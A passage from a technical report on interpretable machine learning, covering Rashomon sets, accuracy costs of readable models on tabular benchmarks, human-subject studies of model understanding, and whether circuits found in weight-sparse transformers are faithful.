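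For sparse decision trees, an algorithm can list the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to do this on real datasets. Like OSDT, it uses bounds to skip most of the search, but it has to keep every tree that could fall within the margin. In the earlier example, the best tree had an objective of 0.18, so OSDT could skip a group of trees whose objective was at least 0.185. With a margin of 0.01, the cut-off rises to 0.19, and TreeFARMS has to examine that group. An expert can then go through the list and pick a tree that uses sensible features. The list contains only sparse trees, though, so it can't show how much accuracy a black box would add.

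### What noise does to the set

Rudin expects simple models to do well mainly when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical features can have different outcomes. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of cases and a simpler one about 14%. With a margin of three points, the simpler model is outside the Rashomon set. Now suppose that chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. Each model's error becomes:

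new error = 0.2 + 0.6 × old error

The errors are now 26% and 28.4%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so the simpler model is in the set.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second mechanism, which depends on what analysts do. Noise makes the measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on validation data than on training data. Analysts notice this and switch to shallower trees or a stronger penalty. This shrinks the class of models, and a larger share of the smaller class performs nearly as well as its best model. The paper shows this increase in share on 19 datasets, and shows on four datasets that cross-validation selects shallower CART trees as noise increases.

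This explains why analysts with noisy data end up with simple models, but it doesn't guarantee that simple models are as accurate as complex ones. A large share of good models in a small class means only that many models are close to the best one *in that class*. In the example above, the simpler model is 2.4 points worse, and with enough data an algorithm can find the better one.

### Where the argument fails

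Rudin accepts that complex networks are better for images and language. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the labels have little noise to hide a complex model's advantage. The language models in this report fit that pattern. Weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Steerling-8B scores below comparable models.

The argument also fails if the simple class contains no accurate models. For the machine that fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, there may be thousands of accurate trees, but any linear classifier gets at least one of the four valve combinations wrong, for an error of at least 25%.

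When the Rashomon ratio was small, Semenova and colleagues sometimes found large differences between algorithms. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on what counts as interpretable and how much extra error is acceptable.

This explains part of Rudin's disagreement with Breiman, who gave decision trees "an A+" for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was judging CART trees and linear models, while she also includes optimised trees and additive models that fit on a page.

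She also draws on experience. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers who could read the logistic model helped the team find problems in the data. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, similarly reported that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

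These cases show that the constraint need not reduce accuracy. The manhole example also shows a benefit that would not appear in a one-off comparison, although a team could also retrain the black box on the corrected data.

### Current results on tabular data

*TabArena* (June 2025) offers a broader test, using a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. It gives tuned explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the additive models built from shallow trees, an Elo rating of 1,236 and tuned LightGBM a rating of 1,450. Elo ratings measure how often one method beats another, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

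Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint a later leaderboard with 99 entries. The last column shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset is, on average:

| Method | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 861 | 949 | 34.6% (tuned) |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,220 | 21.2% (tuned) |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,368 | 17.7% (tuned) |
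| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | not listed | 4.4% (default) |

Kumo-Tabular is a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network already trained on many other tables. It takes the training examples as context and makes predictions for new ones without changing its weights.

LightGBM is more accurate than the EBM when both are tuned. Tuning adds 184 points to LightGBM and only 28 to the EBM, which is slightly ahead with default settings. Researchers who left LightGBM at its defaults would have seen no sign that readability reduces accuracy.

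Elo ratings exaggerate small but consistent differences, so the last column is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost. TabArena scores two-class problems by AUC, according to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026). If we treat the averages as coming from one dataset on which LightGBM has an AUC of 0.900, the EBM would have about 0.896, the linear model 0.874 and Kumo-Tabular 0.914. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that replacing boosted trees with an additive model reduces accuracy only slightly on average, while a linear model reduces it considerably more.

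The results support Rudin's view that additive models can nearly match boosted trees. They are harder to reconcile with her 2025 statement that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. The leaderboard doesn't separate noisy datasets from others, so she may still be right about the noisiest ones. But boosted trees alone are now an outdated benchmark for readable models.

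The leaderboard also doesn't measure how readable each EBM is. Someone who needs a model with ten curves may lose more accuracy than these figures indicate.

Other recent comparisons have similar gaps:

- Dimitriadis and colleagues reached the top third of their rankings without tuning their additive model. But it uses every pair of features, so the result is not evidence about short models. They also describe a study by Kruschel and colleagues in which additive models were competitive with five black boxes on 20 datasets.
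- Billa et al. compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with up to 50 tuning trials each. For regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly beat linear models. For classification, most methods overlapped. The study lists no black box among its methods, so it can help people choose a readable model but can't measure what readability costs.
- *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable neural network matched XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly worse on a third. These are its creators' own tests of their method.

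### Studies that found a real cost

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model trained on the same outcomes. It uses this gap to argue for keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, since predictors built from the explanations came close to the black box's accuracy. That would preserve the extra accuracy, but the explanations would have the usual drawbacks of post-hoc methods.

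The losses can be larger. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study in which Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 classification tasks from drug research. On average, the main transparent model trailed random forests by less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The review calls this modest, but a loss close to 0.1 would be more than five times the gap between 0.917 and 0.900. The same review reports a study of policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

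SLIM's sleep apnea score also lost accuracy because of its constraints, with a detection rate almost five percentage points below that of ridge regression. Both are linear models, so the difference comes mainly from the limits on the score's size and points, not from a black box's ability to represent more complex patterns.

### How to make a fair estimate

Published averages can't tell a hospital what a five-row score will cost on its own patients. It has to compare the models on its own data:

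1. Give every model the same examples and features, including any corrections that someone made after reading the simple model.
2. Choose strong benchmarks, such as tuned boosted trees and a tabular foundation model, and give all the models that need tuning a similar budget.
3. Tune each model only on the training part of each split and measure its error on the rest. If the model will score next year's patients, test it on the most recent year.
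4. Compare the models case by case and report an interval for the difference.
5. Count each kind of error by what it costs.

Including an additive model between the linear model and the black box, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends, helps show where the extra accuracy comes from. If the additive model closes most of the accuracy gap, the linear model fell short mainly because it fits a straight line to each feature, and a black box would add little. Within one model family, comparing models trained with different values of λ can show how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in size.

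Testing by date matters because random splits make the test data resemble the training data. BeyondArena, a second benchmark that Cheng and colleagues report, includes datasets split by time or by group. On its classification tasks, tuned linear models are only 22 Elo points behind tuned random forests, compared with 189 on TabArena. The two benchmarks use different datasets, so the splits may not explain the smaller gap, but it is risky to assume that a lead on random splits will hold on later data.

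Suppose the hospital tests a black box and a short score on the same 2,000 patients:

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 100 | 140 | 240 (12%) |
| Short score | 90 | 180 | 270 (13.5%) |

The black box is 1.5 percentage points more accurate. Suppose it alone is right about 90 patients and the score alone is right about 60. The standard error of the difference is then:

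√(90 + 60 − 30²/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.6 points

This gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.7 points. If the hospital ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate groups of patients, the interval would widen to −0.6 to 3.6, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the test had found no difference. The paired interval applies only to these two fitted models, so the hospital should also repeat the training on other splits.

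The total number of errors may be the wrong thing to compare. If a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, the black box's weighted errors total 10 × 100 + 140 = 1,140 and the score's total 10 × 90 + 180 = 1,080, so the score is better despite being less accurate. The two are equal when a missed case is as bad as four false alarms. Before relying on this result, the hospital should use validation data to set each model's threshold for the relative harm of the two kinds of error, because a lower threshold might let the black box catch more cases too.

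## Test whether the model has become easier to understand

A hospital that accepts 1.5 points of extra error to use a short score instead of a black box expects its doctors to understand the score better, but someone has to test whether they do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts use the model for their real work, such as diagnosing patients. This is the most direct evidence and the most expensive.
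- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simplified task. They might predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and the researcher calculates a proxy such as the number of leaves.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. Most of the evidence for readable training still comes from proxies, the third level. ExpO's house price task, however, was human-grounded. The neurologists who rated dementia rules were experts, but they gave opinions and didn't diagnose anyone.

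### Seeing the formula didn't help people catch its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

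In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model's predictions on typical apartments no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because participants were on average less accurate than the model.

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overestimate *less* than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

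Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients disappeared. In a fourth, with 800 people, the coefficients again made corrections worse, but the effect was not significant when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A hospital could use both ideas by asking doctors for their own estimate first and flagging unusual patients.

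These experiments cover one kind of model and one subject, and the participants weren't experts. The researchers found the flaw by reading the coefficients, which showed that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, and they designed the test apartment accordingly. The asthma weight in the pneumonia model was found in a similar way. Transparency helped people auditing a model but not people using it to make a series of quick decisions, so a model that passes a test of one use may fail a test of the other.

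### New concepts slow readers more than extra lines

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long breaks. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. These are the estimated extra seconds per correct answer:

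| Addition | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In these rules, a new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs. Each one slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines, while the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the combination was written out each time than when it was defined once under a name. A penalty on length would favour the named version because it is shorter.

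The aliens' concepts were new to everyone, though. A cardiologist who sees "heart failure" in a rule doesn't have to look it up, so the result is a stronger reason to avoid invented terms than familiar ones.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, so participants took longer when the task was harder. Someone testing a score for use in an emergency department should therefore set a time limit, because doctors in a hurry may make mistakes instead of slowing down.

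Tree depth can also be misleading. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tests how well AI agents recover decision rules, found that depth alone doesn't capture how complex a rule is, so it also measures how many of 100 examples a rule about a single field could get right. If a single-field rule gets 97 right, a tree of depth four is much easier to work out than its depth suggests.

### Predicting a model without understanding it

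Asking people to predict a model's output is the most common test of understanding, but people can pass it for the wrong reasons.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Without being told the algorithm's rule, each person studied a ranked feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

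Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the algorithm's concept came readily to mind, formed a single idea, and worked the way the person would apply it. Accuracy was highest for algorithms that met all three conditions and close to chance for the others. One algorithm that meets them ranks posts by writing quality, using scores from the language model GPT-4o. Another counts first-person pronouns. It is far simpler to compute, but it fails the first condition because few people would think of it.

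People could easily follow the pronoun rule if it were written down, so the study isn't evidence against short rules. The writing-quality example is a bigger problem for anyone testing a readable model. People can predict which writing a language model will rate highly because they would rate it similarly, even if they know nothing about how the model works. So a test needs a control group that sees only the model's answers. If that group predicts new answers as well as the group that sees the readable model, the readable form didn't help people predict them.

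Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed such prior knowledge by using artificial curves. A simulated AI sorted the curves by whether they contained a particular peak or a particular valley, and an explanation highlighted where to look. For some of the 200 participants, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered only part of the right region:

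| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People would score 50% by guessing. At 70% overlap, the explanations had become almost useless, and the difference in scores between 85% and 100% overlap could have been chance. Even perfect explanations helped only some people, who did very well while others stayed near 50%, so the average score doesn't show this split.

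Some participants predicted accurately but named the wrong pattern, which is a good reason to ask people to name the pattern as well as make predictions. Asking them how well they understood is less useful, because their ratings matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

Researchers who propose new interpretable models often run much smaller studies. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested its model on 25 people, who answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. It also compared the model with a GA²M. The paper acknowledges that practice or tiredness could have affected this comparison, because everyone saw the new model first.

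### Descriptions that still work on new text

Even a small sparse language model has tens of thousands of non-zero weights, too many for any participant to read. Software could instead describe each weight and check whether the description makes correct predictions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim use this approach to describe when a weight matters.

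They set one weight to zero, which researchers call *ablating* it, and record which of the model's predictions change. A language model looks at the passages with the largest changes and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short computer functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". Each candidate gets two scores, based on how much the loss rises when the weight is missing:

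- **Recovery** is the share of this rise that disappears when the weight works only where the description applies.
- **Inverse** is the share that disappears when the weight works only everywhere else.

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0010 without it. If the loss is 2.0001 when the weight works only where the description applies, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.0009 when the weight works only elsewhere, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.9, above the required 0.75. Descriptions may cover at most half of the text, because one that applied everywhere would score 1 without explaining anything.

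Picking the best of 100 candidates rewards luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore divide the text into 12 slices and use the first to write and choose the description. They check it on a second slice and then on the other ten. A weight counts as *robustly* interpretable if its average over those ten is high enough and clearly better than an uninformative description would achieve. The percentages below refer to non-zero weights:

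| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. On the original text, the proportion of interpretable weights is less than twice as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. With the robust test, it is more than six times as high, because most of the dense model's apparent successes were luck.

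The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. This range matches none of these columns, and the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated. Both ends lie between the robust and single-slice rates, so the figures probably come from a less strict test than the robust one. The robust rates are safer to quote.

Even those rates depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing it moved the results by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The results also depend on which tokens the descriptions can refer to. For example, one weight helps the code model determine whether a quotation is still open. Its best description scored −0.98 when it could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when it could look back up to eight tokens. Some weights that fail the test may therefore have a simple role that the descriptions can't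 express.

The test also doesn't show what a weight does once it is active. If a weight matters at two-digit numbers, a reader knows where to look for its effect but not what the effect is. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss most are robustly interpretable, and the rest lack even this partial description.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

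Leo Gao and colleagues found their small circuits by pruning, that is, searching for the fewest parts of a trained model that can do a task. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but the result was weaker on a third. Drori then checked whether the circuits were faithful, meaning that they do the task the way the whole model does.

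One check used a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", or with "when" if the sentence was about a woman. Nothing in ordinary stories would train a model to do this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, while the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes for a similar loss. Pruning can evidently assemble a behaviour from parts of the model that don't produce it in normal use.

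Drori also compared what individual parts do before and after pruning. One node in a circuit separated questions from statements, but in the whole model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. An attention head attended mainly to a person's name in the whole model, but equally to every word in the circuit. Uniform attention still worked there because the circuit had kept only nodes that respond to names.

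Unfaithful circuits can also fail on slightly different inputs. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules fit equally well:

- Use the pronoun for the first person.
- Use the pronoun for the opposite sex to the second person.

The rules disagree when both names are male or both are female. The whole model was right 81% of the time on these sentences, compared with 89% on mixed pairs, so it wasn't relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

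Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed. The experiments are weak evidence on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea, since a better search might find faithful circuits in the same models. Drori also set the nodes outside a circuit to zero, while Leo Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though ones with around 100 nodes just to match pronouns. The successful predictions from the bracket circuit suggest that pruning doesn't always mislead.

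### Better ways to test a circuit

Some of the distortion comes from a step that rescales a model's hidden state to a standard size. Removing most nodes makes the hidden state smaller, so this step amplifies whatever is left, and a few weak nodes can look sufficient. Drori tried using the whole model's scale instead. The circuits became much larger, but they handled matching names better in one model and worse in another, so this doesn't solve the problem.

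A reader's comment on Drori's post proposes *adversarial ablation*. Ordinary pruning removes everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide parts that matter. Suppose a circuit adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and two nodes outside it add 5 and −5. Removing both nodes leaves the score at 2, so the circuit looks complete. Removing only the first lowers the score to −3, and the model gets the answer wrong.

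In adversarial ablation, a second search looks for the combination of nodes outside the circuit whose removal does the most damage. The circuit passes if it still works without them. The comment adds that the search should use the same combination for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

Drori suggests choosing a measure of faithfulness first, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. Until someone does that, the 16-fold difference in circuit size that Leo Gao and colleagues reported is stronger evidence about circuits that can do a task than about how the models actually do it.

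### Why a measure loses value once someone optimises it

Suppose a faithful account of some behaviour needs 40 nodes, but a shortcut that fits the same examples needs only 12. A search for the smallest circuit will return the shortcut if it finds it, and a more thorough search is more likely to do so. Drori made a similar choice early on, switching to zeros because they gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later doubted that the circuits were really better.

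The same risk applies to anything training rewards. A concept layer can match its labels perfectly while other information leaks through it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to have more robustly interpretable weights. This might well produce more readable models, but a high rate would then be weaker evidence of readability, and someone would have to find a different test.

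Optimising a measure does no harm when the measure is exactly what the reader needs. If a score has to fit on a card, a limit of five rows ensures that it does, however heavily the model was optimised to meet it. But it would be a mistake to treat the five rows as proof that doctors understand the score.

### Is an ordinary dense model the right comparison?

Whether a sparse model seems easier to understand than a dense one depends on how hard someone has tried to understand the dense one. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 feed-forward neurons in an ordinary language model are enough to control whether its verbs agree with their subjects. Another task was to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

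Dense models compete better with sparse models than the single-weight results suggest. A dense model spreads each computation over many weights, so testing one weight at a time favours sparse models. A dense model could fail that test almost completely and still have neurons that people can use to trace a behaviour.

But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the comment that proposed adversarial ablation, the writer also suspects, but hadn't checked, that recent work on neurons has the same problem with cancelling parts as Drori's circuits. The neuron results therefore don't show that sparse training is unnecessary, but they do show that its benefit should be measured against the best available analysis of a dense model, including one based on neurons. Sparse training has to beat that analysis by enough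 to justify using much more compute.

### A checklist for testing understanding

1. Before training, write down what people will use the model for, and what result would count as no improvement.
2. Test people like the intended readers. Assign them at random to the new model, the old one, or a version that shows only the predictions. If each person sees several models, vary the order.
3. Ask them to predict outputs, say what would change a decision, find planted mistakes and state the rule in their own words. Record the time they take, and don't rely on their ratings.
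4. Include unusual cases, and try asking for people's own judgement before they see the model.
5. Recruit enough people. Baer and colleagues had about 50 in each group, which they expected to reveal differences of 8.6 percentage points, and one of their main comparisons was still inconclusive.
6. If software describes parts of the model, test each description on several pieces of text that played no role in writing or choosing it. Run the same procedure on a comparable dense model.
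7. Give any method that finds circuits a nonsense task. Check that the parts behave the same way in the whole model, and try inputs that separate the rules that would fit the original examples.
8. Keep at least one test out of both training and tuning.
9. Compare the result with the best analysis of an ordinary model that a similar budget would pay for.
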